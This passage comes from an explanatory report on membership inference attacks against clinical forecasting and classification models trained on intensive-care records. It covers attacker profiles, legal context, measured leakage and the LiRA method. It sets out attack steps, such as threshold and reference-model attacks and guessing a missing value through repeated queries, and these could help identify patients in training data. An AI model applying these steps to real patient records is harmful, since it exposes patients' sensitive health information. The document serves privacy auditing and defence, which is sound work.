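The same regulation requires developers to analyse each tool's risks, including risks to privacy, and to take steps to reduce them. They must also publish a summary of these practices, as ONC's *DSI Criterion Resource Guide* (2024) explains. A test for membership inference would fit into such an analysis, though the regulation does not mention one.

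Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that a new rule removes both the list of facts for predictive tools and the risk-management requirements. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026 and urges hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment.

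This makes little difference to attackers, because the rule never made the training average public. It may matter more to patients, because from that date the certification rules will no longer require developers to consider privacy risks in their predictive tools. A hospital that wants a membership inference test will have to ask for it.

### Reference data, reference models and known members

A reference model, which the attacker trains or obtains, helps distinguish members from patients who are easy to predict. Suppose the target model has a loss of 0.28 on Helen's window and a similar model from another hospital has a loss of 0.45. The gap suggests that Helen's record was in the target's training data. If both models have a loss of 0.15 on the patient who recovered smoothly from surgery, the low loss is not evidence of membership.

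Knolle and colleagues tested how few resources an attacker needs, using chest X-rays instead of intensive-care records. They attacked two published models, one trained on images from Stanford and the other on images from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC. Their only reference model came from the same software library and was trained on a separate X-ray collection called PadChest. They trained no models themselves for this attack, which can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. For each target image, they also needed the models' outputs for 500 other images as reference data. The attacker does not have to know whether those images were in the training data.

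The attack AUC was 0.61 for the Stanford model and 0.65 for the Boston model. In each test, the members came from one hospital and the non-members from the other, so differences between the hospitals' images may have affected the scores. A real attacker would face such differences too, but these figures are not comparable with those from tests that draw both groups from the same hospital.

Attackers who train their own reference models have to do more work, but a realistic amount. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments, with hundreds of models on each of seven datasets, would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Getting the data is harder, because an attacker needs records similar to those of the target model's patients.

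Known members of the training set are even harder to find. Koren and colleagues gave their attacker samples of 450 members and 450 non-members, and used part of each sample to train a second model to tell the two groups apart. This removes the need for reference models. The set-up suits their purpose, which was to estimate the worst case before a developer releases a model. An outsider would first have to learn who was in the training data from another source, perhaps from patients who knew that a study had used their records.

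### Attacks on models in use

The X-ray test is the closest of these experiments to an attack by an outsider, because Knolle et al. did not train the target models. But they knew which images belonged to which training collection and used that knowledge to check their guesses. Koren et al. and Fracarolli et al. attacked forecasting models they had trained themselves. None of these experiments used membership inference against patients through a tool in clinical use.

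A lack of suspicious queries is weak evidence of safety. The attack can take a single query, which looks the same as a doctor's request for a prediction, and an attacker who has downloaded the weights sends the hospital no queries. Even the extra queries for reference data need not stand out. Knolle and colleagues used the other target images as reference data, so all the queries looked alike.

The table ranks possible attackers on a model trained on a hospital's private records. The ranking is a judgement based on the requirements above, because the experiments did not study who would carry out such an attack.

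| Rank | Attacker | Patient's record | Scoring access | Cut-off or extras | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's own staff | Complete | Full, with weights | Training average and known members | None, but they can simply look up who is in the training data |
| 2 | Hospital staff who use the tool | Complete | Forecast, probability or risk category | Later patients as known non-members | The tool may not accept past records |
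| 3 | Buyer of stolen charts | Complete if the thieves took hourly data | Only if the model or an interface is public | Public records from other hospitals | Finding a model that may have used these patients |
| 4 | Insurer | Bills, and sometimes the chart | Only if the model or an interface is public | Public records from other hospitals | Obtaining hourly measurements |
| 5 | The patient | Complete, on request | Only if the model or an interface is public | Usually a published test error at best | Putting the record into the model's format |
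| 6 | Relative | Outcome and a few results | Only if the model or an interface is public | Usually a published test error at best | Too few measurements |

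## What would an attacker learn, and why are intensive-care records sensitive?

An attacker who correctly labels Helen Marsh a member learns that she is one of the patients the developers selected. This may reveal almost nothing about her if the developers included everyone from a large general population, but if they included only patients with one disease, it reveals that she has had that disease.

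Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A successful attack reveals that the person has cancer, which the blood results the attacker submits might not show on their own.

| Training patients | What membership would show about Helen |
|---|---|
| All of eICU | She was in intensive care at one of 208 US hospitals in 2014 or 2015 |
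| All of MIMIC-III | She was in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 |
| Only sepsis patients from one hospital | She had sepsis and received treatment there |
| Only immunotherapy patients | She has had cancer |

The way developers chose their patients determines what an attacker learns from membership in the training data, whatever outcome the model predicts. Developers of a sepsis alarm need records of patients with and without sepsis, so membership does not show that a patient had it. But if a model forecasts blood pressure in lymphoma patients, membership would reveal that a patient had lymphoma, although the model predicts nothing about cancer.

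If a model was trained on one hospital's records, membership reveals where and roughly when a person received care. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) lists the institution and its location among the things an attacker could learn. Knowing the hospital reveals more about a patient if it is a cancer centre than if it is a general hospital that treats a whole city.

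All of this assumes that the label is right. Suppose 1% of the applicants an insurer tests were in the immunotherapy model's training data. With a TPR/FPR ratio of 3, a "member" label raises the probability that an applicant was in the data from 1% to about 3%. With a ratio of 20, it rises to about 17%, which is far from proof but might be enough for an unscrupulous insurer to act on. A "non-member" label is almost useless to the insurer, because most people with cancer were treated elsewhere. Zhumagambetov and colleagues mention that disclosure could also harm a patient's future employment, and note that datasets built around one disease are very common in medicine.

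### Doesn't the attacker already know?

Someone attacking a forecasting model needs 48 hours of Helen's measurements. Only an intensive care unit produces a record like that, so the attacker already knows she was in one. Her chart probably also shows the hospital, the dates and her lymphoma. The attacker would learn only that developers used her stay to train a model, which is hardly more sensitive than knowing that the hospital counted it in its annual statistics. Attacks on many disease-specific models would also reveal little, because a person with enough of the chart to run the attack can usually read the diagnosis in it.

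The objection is largely correct when the attacker has a complete, named chart. The replies to it concern attackers who have less information, or uses of the attack that do not depend on harm from revealing membership.

An attacker might have some of Helen's measurements but not her diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues tested attacks with partial ECGs, as well as the partial emergency records mentioned earlier. Attacks were generally less successful with partial data, but some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only one of the ECG's twelve leads. These results answer the objection only if being in the training group reveals something that the partial record does not. A relative who knows Helen's vital signs from an emergency visit already knows about the visit, and would learn more only if the developers had selected patients by disease. The intensive-care forecasting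 tests described earlier gave the attacker the whole window, so they do not show how well an attack would work with half of it. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider membership inference far more concerning if it succeeds with much less information about the person.

The attacker might instead have a record without a name. A chart from eICU could belong to any of 139,367 people. If membership in one hospital's training data revealed where the chart came from, the number of candidates would fall to about 670 on average, and age, sex and an unusual diagnosis might narrow it to one. But this attack could fail at several points, because the attacker needs a model trained only on that hospital's patients, a reliable "member" label and then an outside source, such as a news story, to supply the name.

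Knowing that a patient is in a dataset can also help an attacker infer other facts about them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A table counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows those three facts about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the table, may be able to read off the diagnosis. In a later example, a research institute judges similar data safe partly because nobody with access knows who took part. That reasoning would no longer hold if the institute also released a model trained on the same patients and the model revealed who took part.

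In principle, the same kind of scoring can help an attacker recover a missing measurement:

1. Take Helen's record, with one early creatinine value missing.
2. Submit the record several times, with a different plausible value in the gap each time.
3. Compare each forecast with her real later measurements and keep the value that gives the lowest loss.

A creatinine of 1.9 may fit Helen's later measurements best because of how kidneys behave, in which case a model trained only on other patients could produce the same value. Tonekaboni and colleagues illustrate the difference between learning general medical patterns and memorizing a patient's record with two imagined 36-year-olds. A model should infer tuberculosis in the one with a cough and weight loss. It should not infer tuberculosis in the one who has only high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's diagnosis was in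 the training data.

Knowing that a patient was in the training data is often harmless, so the strongest reason to test for membership inference is that it measures memorisation. Suppose someone could reconstruct a patient's lactate values from a model, but only if her record was in the training data. They could then determine whether she was a member by attempting the reconstruction and checking the result against her chart. A model that resisted every possible membership attack would therefore also resist this kind of reconstruction. However, developers can run only the attacks that exist, so one failed attack does not establish that a model is safe. A successful attack suggests that the model retains information specific to individual patients, even if nobody yet knows how to extract more than whether they were in the training data.

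Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that detecting membership does not by itself indicate a privacy risk, especially when the training data are de-identified. They propose examining what information the attacker had to supply. They consider the privacy risk significant if a successful attack needs details that single out one person, such as a unique diagnosis, but not if the details could fit many people.

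This is a sensible test for the lists of diagnosis and treatment codes they studied, but it is hard to apply to hourly measurements. Two days of Helen's blood pressures, lactates and drug doses almost certainly match no other patient, so nearly every successful attack on an intensive-care forecast would fail the test. Yet a stranger could not learn her name from those numbers. How serious membership inference is for these models depends on whether a unique but nameless record counts as identifying, which in turn depends on who else holds a copy of the record.

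### Measurements as fingerprints

Six results from one blood sample can be enough to single out a patient. If each result could take 20 equally likely values, there would be 64 million (20⁶) possible combinations, while MIMIC-IV has only 65,366 patients with an intensive-care stay. Real results vary less, because many are near normal and some rise and fall together. But intensive-care patients' results are often far from normal, and their blood is tested repeatedly.

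Two studies examined how someone could use a patient's laboratory results to find that patient's record. In *The false security of blind dates* (2012), James Cimino tested whether removing dates from blood tests made them harder to match to a patient. Removing the dates could make matching harder when the searcher had a single result, but it made almost no difference when the searcher had a whole panel of results from the same sample. In *Reducing patient re-identification risk for laboratory results within research datasets* (2013), Ravi Atreya and colleagues considered an attacker who has five to seven of a patient's results and looks for them in a de-identified research database. They tried altering the stored values enough to mislead the search without changing how a doctor would interpret them.

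The timing of Helen's samples also makes her record more distinctive. The gaps between samples reflect the course of her illness and her doctors' habits, and MIMIC's date shift preserves those gaps. An hourly grid hides the exact minutes, but the mask still shows which hours contained a lactate measurement.

Rare events can single out a patient even without precise numbers. A cardiac arrest on the second day, followed by dialysis and an unusual antidote, might occur only once in a database. Tonekaboni and colleagues give special attention to diagnoses and procedures that appear only once in the training data, because records containing them are easier to re-identify.

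Most of these fingerprints work only against another copy of the same measurements. A lactate reading from Helen's intensive-care stay will not match a blood test she has next year. The EDPB similarly says that records of a physiological state may be hard to link to other data if the state varies over time and many patients have similar values. To put Helen's name to an anonymous chart, an attacker needs the original values from her patient portal, her insurer or a stolen hospital file.

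ECG traces may be an exception, because each person's heartbeat has lasting features. Help Net Security's *Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets* reports on researchers who want hospitals to treat ECGs as biometric data, like fingerprints. This is a much greater concern for models trained on continuous traces from bedside monitors than for models that receive one heart rate per hour.

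The Washington State matching described earlier relied on postcodes and admission dates, not measurements. It succeeded for 43% of the news stories, and the state responded by restricting access to the data. The same method would work less well on MIMIC or eICU, because HIPAA's safe harbor rule removes exact dates and keeps at most the first three digits of a postcode.

Such attacks also appear to be rare in practice. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that researchers searched more than 10,000 US media publications from September 2016 to September 2021 and found no case of anyone re-identifying a patient from publicly available health data. Over the same period, thieves stole the health records of nearly 100 million people from systems that were supposed to be secure. A press search would miss anyone who re-identified patients quietly, and it would be even less likely to find a membership inference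 attack. Still, the comparison suggests that theft is usually an easier way to get diagnoses. Theft could also enable membership inference by giving attackers named records to test against a model.

### Use without consent

Zhumagambetov and colleagues point out that hospitals cannot obtain informed consent for data they routinely collect in intensive care. Many patients are unconscious or sedated when they arrive. Researchers may assemble the database years later, when some patients have died and others have moved. For MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital's ethics board waived the requirement for individual consent.

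This weakens a common defence of research risks, that the participants accepted them. A volunteer in a drug trial can read about the privacy risks and decline to take part, but Helen may never learn that her stay is in a database or that a company used it to train a model.

A patient might want to know whether a model was trained on her records, and membership inference could in theory help her, since she can obtain her own chart. But a "member" label would be weak evidence in a dispute. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Jie Zhang and colleagues argue that proof requires a reliable estimate of the false-positive rate. To estimate it, she would need to know how the same model would have behaved without her data, and an outsider normally has no model trained that way to compare.

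Under European law, a hospital can sometimes use patient data for research without consent, but it still needs a legal basis and a specific exemption for health data. Under the EDPB's guidelines, it needs both even to anonymize the records. The hospital must also tell patients that it will use their data to produce anonymous information.

### US law

Under HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify records either by having an expert certify that the risk of re-identification is very small or by removing the 18 kinds of identifier listed in the safe harbor rule. The rule, reproduced in PhysioNet's *The HIPAA Safe Harbor Rule*, covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient's own. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

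Once the data meet either standard, HIPAA no longer restricts their use, so developers may train models on them. The safe harbor list concerns what a record contains. It does not include lactate values or blood pressures, however unusual, or any test of whether a trained model behaves differently on the patients it was trained on. An expert could consider membership inference when certifying data or a model, but the rule does not prescribe a method.

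The list is of little use to a hospital that trains a model on its own identifiable charts, because the model's parameters have no column of names to delete. The model may still contain information about patients.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so whether it applies to a trained model depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should judge each case.

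A model qualifies only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data from the model itself and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can reach.

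The EDPB suggests that developers test their models against attacks including membership inference. It adds that passing such a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Regulators should also look at whether the developers limited overfitting, used differential privacy and documented their results. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can conclude that the developers have breached their duty to demonstrate compliance.

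The opinion does not analyse the GDPR's special rules for health data, which is a large omission for hospitals. It also leaves open whether a successful membership inference attack is enough on its own to make a model personal data.

The 2026 guidelines treat membership inference as a possible breach of anonymity, using the example of a dataset that reveals that a man called Alex belongs to a rowing club. An inference counts only if it concerns one identifiable person, depends on the data under assessment and is liable to affect that person's rights or interests. On this reading, inferring that someone's records were used to train a lymphoma model would probably count, but the same inference about a model trained on every intensive-care patient in a country might not.

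The EDPB proposes checking whether an inference depends on a person's data by comparing the output produced with that person's records to the output produced without them. If the inference works equally well in both cases, it comes from knowledge about people in general. Knolle and colleagues use the same comparison to define a membership inference attack.

A low average leak is not enough under the guidelines, because anonymisation has to work for everyone in the data. But a leak counts only if the attacker has good reason to trust the result. In one example, an analyst infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff, but the method succeeds with confidence for only one employee and the analyst cannot tell which, so the EDPB does not regard this as a breach. For a hospital model, an attack that is right 52% of the time for everyone would probably not matter, but one that confidently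 identified a handful of patients could.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. A software company with no patient charts might therefore hold a hospital's model as anonymous information, even though the hospital could not. But if the company is reasonably likely to pass the model on to someone who can identify the patients, the model becomes personal information for the company too. Publishing the model's weights makes it hard to rule out such a recipient.

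These guidelines are not final. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB adopted them for consultation in July 2026 and that the consultation ran until 30 October. Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026) reported that summer that EU institutions were negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package of reforms that could change core concepts of the GDPR.

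### PhysioNet's terms

Anyone who downloads MIMIC is also bound by a contract. PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0* prohibits identifying patients or institutions and limits use to lawful scientific research. Its obligations continue after the agreement ends. Researchers who publish their results openly must share their code.

The agreement does not mention trained models. Only MIMIC's separate sharing guidelines cover them. A researcher can meet the duty to share code without releasing the trained weights.

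These terms bind only the people who sign them, and someone who obtains Helen's chart elsewhere and tests it on a published model may not have signed them. The Boston X-ray model that Knolle and colleagues attacked, for example, came from an open-source library, where users can download it without applying to PhysioNet. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a contractual ban is also not equivalent to a legal one, and it can support technical protection but not replace it.

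## How much do models trained on intensive-care records leak?

Fracarolli and colleagues made the most direct measurement, on two forecasting models they had trained without privacy protection, one on MIMIC-III and one on eICU. They ran the threshold attack with the average training error as the cut-off. A training window was 3.55 times as likely as a test window to be labelled a "member" on MIMIC-III, but only 1.32 times as likely on eICU.

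### Two forecasting models

Both models are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In each, an encoder converts 24 hours of a patient's record into an internal summary. A decoder then forecasts the next hour, adds that forecast to the history and repeats this until it has forecast 24 hours.

| | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 | 208 |
| Shortest stay included | 24 hours | 48 hours |
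| Stays | 44,858 | 77,704 |
| Training stays | 28,791 | 49,730 |
| Test stays | 8,878 | 15,541 |
| Variables | 131 | 98 |
| Windows | 342,213 | 868,487 |
| Average test error | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| TPR | 66% | 68% |
| FPR | 18.7% | 51.4% |
| TPR/FPR ratio | 3.55 | 1.32 |

The attack correctly identified about two-thirds of the training windows in both datasets. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because a few very hard windows raise the average training error, which is the cut-off, so most training windows fall below it anyway. The test windows are more informative. If a model forecast new patients as well as its training patients, about two-thirds of the test windows would also fall below the cut-off. On eICU 51% did, and on MIMIC-III only 19%.

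These rates also give a rough minimum for the attack AUC. Joining the single measured point to the two ends of the ROC curve with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.74 for MIMIC-III and 0.58 for eICU. The real curves probably lie above those lines, which would make the real AUCs somewhat higher.

Fracarolli and colleagues plotted the full curves of TPR against FPR, with a close-up of FPRs below 0.1%. They describe the TPR/FPR ratio as especially high at low FPRs for the unprotected models, but don't give a figure for any particular FPR. An attacker who labels very few windows as members can therefore trust those labels more than if the ratio were 3.55.

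The low-FPR end of the curve depends on few patients, however. If the test set contains a fifth of the MIMIC-III windows, as it does of the stays, it has about 68,000 windows, and an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 68 of them. Overlapping windows from one stay tend to have similar losses, so those 68 could come from a few dozen patients or fewer.

### Why did the Boston model leak more?

The two datasets differ in several ways at once, and the experiment does not separate them, so the explanations here are conjecture.

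The most obvious possible explanation for the attack's weaker performance on eICU is the larger training set. eICU supplied about two and a half times as many windows as MIMIC-III, and in the leverage formula the benefit of being in the training data is inversely proportional to the size of the training set. The attacker's advantage, TPR minus FPR, was 48 percentage points on MIMIC-III and 16 on eICU, roughly the drop one might guess from the formula. The match may be a coincidence, because the formula describes the loss of linear models and not the advantage of an attack on a transformer.

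Training on more hospitals could increase or reduce leakage. A model trained on 208 hospitals has to fit many different charting and treatment practices, which may leave it less capacity to memorise individual stays. But a patient from a small hospital with unusual practices has few similar patients in the training data, and should be more exposed than a typical Boston patient.

Differences in data density probably explain little of the gap between eICU and MIMIC-III. The raw eICU data contain three times as many observations per patient per hour as MIMIC-III, but the hourly grid keeps only about a sixth of the eICU measurements, which removes this difference. Afterwards, 90% of the cells are empty in eICU and 89% in MIMIC-III. Because eICU also has fewer columns, an average hour contains about 10 measured cells, compared with 14 in MIMIC-III. The loss for a 24-hour forecast therefore averages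 over about 240 cells on eICU and 340 on MIMIC-III. The extra cells should make the loss slightly less noisy on MIMIC-III, which should help the attacker a little.

Training a third model on a random 40% of the eICU patients would show how much of the difference comes from training-set size. Fracarolli and colleagues do not report such a test.

The developers could not have seen this leakage in the average test error, which was slightly lower on MIMIC-III, where the model leaked far more. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, found something similar in thousands of much simpler models. For one popular type, attack AUC had a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on training records and 0.80 with the generalisation gap, but only 0.27 with accuracy on test records (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation).

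A developer who knows a model's average training and test losses can better estimate how much it leaks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between the ratio of test loss to training loss and the success of LiRA, the best-known likelihood-ratio attack. Fracarolli and colleagues list only test errors, so readers can't calculate this ratio from their results.

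Preen and Smith (2026), however, found in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* that the gap in accuracy was a weak and inconsistent guide to LiRA's success at low FPRs. They trained neural networks on small photographs and on a table of 180 numerical features. The two findings may be compatible, because a classifier can be right equally often on training and test records while being much more confident about the training records, and that confidence affects the loss but not the accuracy.

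### What a ratio of 3.55 tells an attacker

A "member" label multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the attack's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate, which is about 3.5 here. It raises a 50% chance that Helen Marsh's window was in the MIMIC-III training data to 78%, but raises a 1% chance to only about 3.5%.

If an attacker has one window from each of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom were in the training data, the attack will label about 66 of those 100 as members. It will also label 18.7% of the other 9,900 as members, or about 1,850 people, so nearly all of its member labels will be wrong.

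A "non-member" label lowers the odds of membership. On MIMIC-III, 34% of members and 81% of non-members get that label, so it multiplies the odds by 0.34/0.81, or about 0.42. On eICU the factor is 0.66.

| Probability before the attack | MIMIC-III, after "member" | MIMIC-III, after "non-member" | eICU, after "member" | eICU, after "non-member" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 86% | 42% | 70% | 54% |
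| 50% | 78% | 29% | 57% | 40% |
| 10% | 28% | 4.4% | 13% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The top row describes an attacker who already knows that Helen's stay was in the dataset the developers split, with 64% of the stays in each dataset going into training. This attacker can become fairly confident, but learns only whether her stay was in the training portion. Someone who has no idea which hospital treated her starts near the bottom of the table. They would learn more from a reliable answer, but this attack can't give them one. Moving from 1% to an even chance requires a ratio of 99, which only a much stricter cut-off or a better attack could provide.

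### Why the figures could be too high or too low

Fracarolli and colleagues trained the unprotected models until further training brought no real improvement on the training set. A developer who stopped once the error on held-out patients levelled off would probably get a smaller gap and a model that leaks less. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* argues that privacy audits should copy the way developers train models in practice. By that standard, 3.55 may overstate how much a carefully trained forecasting model would leak.

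Other features of the test tend to make it understate leakage. The attack evaluates each window separately, although someone with Helen's whole chart could combine her eleven windows. It is also weaker than attacks that use reference models, as Fracarolli and colleagues acknowledge.

Experiments on clinical text suggest how much these two weaknesses can matter. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) attacked ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on MIMIC notes to fill in hidden words. An attack based on the loss alone had an AUC of 0.66 for single notes and 0.92 for patients when it used all of a patient's notes. Comparing the loss with that of a reference model trained on medical literature raised these figures to 0.90 and 0.99. The gains may be smaller for forecasting models, because neighbouring windows share most of their hours,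 so each adds less new evidence than a separate note would.

### Discharge notes

A discharge summary is easier to obtain than two days of hourly measurements. *De-identification is not enough* (Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a summary alone is enough to attack a model trained on such notes. The target model took a MIMIC-III discharge summary as input and estimated the probability of each of the 50 most common diagnosis and procedure codes. The database's creators had already removed names and other identifiers from the summaries.

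The attack used those 50 probabilities:

1. Collect the target model's outputs for notes that were in its training data and for an equal number that were not.
2. Train a second model, a random forest, on half of these outputs to tell the two groups apart.
3. Use it to label the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

The attack AUC was 0.79, and the attacker's advantage was 0.47. Removing names from the training notes offers no protection, because an attacker can also remove them from the target's note before submitting it. Sarkar and colleagues also cite earlier work by Vakili and Dalianis, in which an attack on a language model succeeded about equally well whether the training notes contained the original names or substitutes.

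The advantage is almost the same as the 0.48 for the MIMIC-III forecasts, but the attackers had very different resources. The forecasting attack needed one published number, while the notes attack learned from the target model's outputs on known members, which an outsider would rarely have. Sarkar and colleagues chose this set-up to measure the worst case. A real attacker would have to train an imitation of the target on other notes and would probably do less well.

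They repeated the test with fewer training notes and with shorter ones, measuring length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table shows the attacker's advantage:

| Training notes | Up to 4,000 tokens each | Up to 3,000 | Up to 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,066 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 6,050 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 4,033 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Shorter notes contain less detail that could set one patient apart, so the decline from left to right makes sense. The classifier also became less useful. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its assigned codes that were correct with the share of the correct codes it found, fell from 0.71 in the top left corner to 0.64 in the bottom right.

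The decline in leakage from the largest training set to the smallest is harder to explain, because the leverage formula implies the opposite. The network may have made fewer adjustments while training on the smaller sets and so fitted them less closely. Some of the differences may also be noise, since the results have no error ranges. Either way, a larger training set does not guarantee less leakage, which weakens the conjecture that size explains the low figure on eICU.

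Sarkar and colleagues' 2024 study attacked a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* reports a similar result outside intensive care, an AUC of 0.71 for an attack on an overfitted classifier of oncologists' notes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 0.82, so the true figure could be close to chance or higher than Sarkar and colleagues' result.

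### Death, sepsis and length of stay

No one appears to have published a membership inference attack, whether with likelihood ratios or simpler methods, on models that warn of sepsis or predict length of stay from intensive-care records. Two studies have attacked models that predict death, but both used a short list of facts about each patient instead of an hourly record.

The larger one is Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, which tested three models trained on 57,839 MIMIC-IV records. Each model used only age, sex and six vital signs. The attack followed Shokri and colleagues' approach with four reference models, and Eniolade converted its accuracy into a resistance score:

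resistance = 1 − 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

The simplest model, a logistic regression, scored 0.965, which means the attack was right 51.75% of the time. The other two models scored 1, which means the attack did no better than chance. With at most 400 test records, chance alone could easily move the accuracy by two points or more, so even the first result is no evidence of a leak.

This is roughly what we would expect from theory. In linear regression, the average leverage equals the number of weights divided by the number of records. The logistic regression has nine weights, and 9/57,839 is about 0.00016, so including a typical patient in training would change the error for that patient by less than 0.02%. A transformer with 131 variables and 24 hours of input has far more capacity to memorise. Eniolade's results are reassuring about very small models trained on very large datasets, but do not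 carry over to forecasting models.

Preen and Smith's 2025 study used a stronger attack, LiRA, on smaller groups of patients. Each attack used 100 reference models, and the targets were decision trees and two methods that combine many trees. Two of the study's six datasets came from intensive care. One contained 1,776 patients with respiratory failure from MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III, and the other 1,177 patients with heart failure from MIMIC-III.

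A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort patients into groups called leaves, and bases each patient's prediction on the training patients in the same leaf. If Helen is the only training patient in her leaf, the prediction for her is her own outcome. The riskiest models accordingly had many levels of questions and few patients per leaf.

Preen and Smith tested about 73,600 combinations of data, method and settings across all six datasets. LiRA caught more members than random guessing would, by a statistically significant margin, in only 451 combinations at one very low FPR and 97 at an even lower one. These small numbers do not show that the models were safe, because the datasets had too few patients to reliably separate a real leak from luck. At an FPR of 0.1%, even all 1,177 heart-failure patients together would allow only one false positive. When Preen and Smith instead compared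 the records that LiRA rated most and least likely to be members, the top group almost always contained significantly more members. This shows that the models did leak, but not how reliably an attacker could identify the most exposed patients, which the datasets were too small to measure.

The most recent audit concerns much larger models. In *Osler*, Balachandran (2026) released two models, with 4.6 and 8.4 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. The models choose between fixed answers to questions about a patient's record, such as which billing group applies. About a third of their training examples came from MIMIC-IV, including its emergency and general hospital records.

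Balachandran compared the models' losses on 2,000 examples that both had seen in training (members) with their losses on 2,000 examples from later patients (non-members). The attack AUC was 0.588 for the larger model and 0.564 for the smaller one. But the original models already scored about 0.54 on the same test before this training. The members were admitted before 2014 and the non-members from 2014 onwards, and differences in wording and in the mix of cases were enough to tell some of them apart. The same problem was larger in the ClinicalBERT test, where the AUC of the simple loss attack rose from 0.66 to 0.81 when the non-members came from a different collection of notes.

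Subtracting the original models' scores leaves an increase of 0.047 for the larger model and 0.025 for the smaller. Both are below the limit of 0.05 that Balachandran had set in advance for releasing the models. But the 95% confidence interval for the larger model runs from 0.032 to 0.063, so its true increase could be above the limit.

The choice of members also affected the result. Each model had seen only about 15% of the prepared training examples by the end of training. In a separate test on 4,000 examples, Balachandran did not limit the members to those the model had seen, and the attack AUC was 0.50 for both models. An auditor who had run only that test would have found no leak.

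## How much more do reference models and many records per patient reveal?

The threshold attack labels a patient a member whenever the model's error is low, but some patients are easy to predict whether or not they were in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on a classifier of small photographs. The threshold attack was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members, because a very low loss mostly meant that the image was easy to classify. Every image among the 1% with the highest losses was a non-member, so a very high loss was good evidence that an image was not in the training data.

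Two attacks avoid this problem by comparing the target model with reference models, which show how hard each record is to predict.

### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) estimates what a record's score would be in each of two cases, with the record in training and without it:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar patients, half of them with Helen Marsh's record and half without.
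2. Score her record with every reference model. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores separately for the models trained with her record ("in") and without it ("out").
3. Obtain the target model's score s on the same record and calculate

likelihood ratio = N(s; μ_in, σ_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out)

Here N is the height of a bell curve at s. For a classifier, s is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The raw loss is not used because it does not follow a bell curve. A ratio above 1 favours membership, and the attacker answers "member" when the ratio exceeds a chosen cut-off. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) uses the logarithm of this ratio as the attack score, so 0 means no evidence either way.

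For a forecast, the score can be the loss itself. Suppose reference models have an average loss of 0.90 on the window in which Helen's blood pressure collapsed if they trained on it and 1.10 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both cases. If the target model's loss is 0.92, the ratio is

exp[((0.92 − 1.10)² − (0.92 − 0.90)²) / (2 × 0.08²)] = exp(2.5), or about 12

For the patient who recovered smoothly, the averages might be 0.150 and 0.152, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A loss of 0.150 then gives a ratio of 1.005, which is almost no evidence. With a cut-off of 0.40, the threshold attack would have labelled this patient a member and Helen a non-member.

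On the photographs, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while the threshold attack identified none. Comparing each image's loss with its own cut-off, midway between the two averages, identified 1.7%. Fitting bell curves to scaled scores raised this to 5.6%, and also submitting mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

### Online and offline attacks

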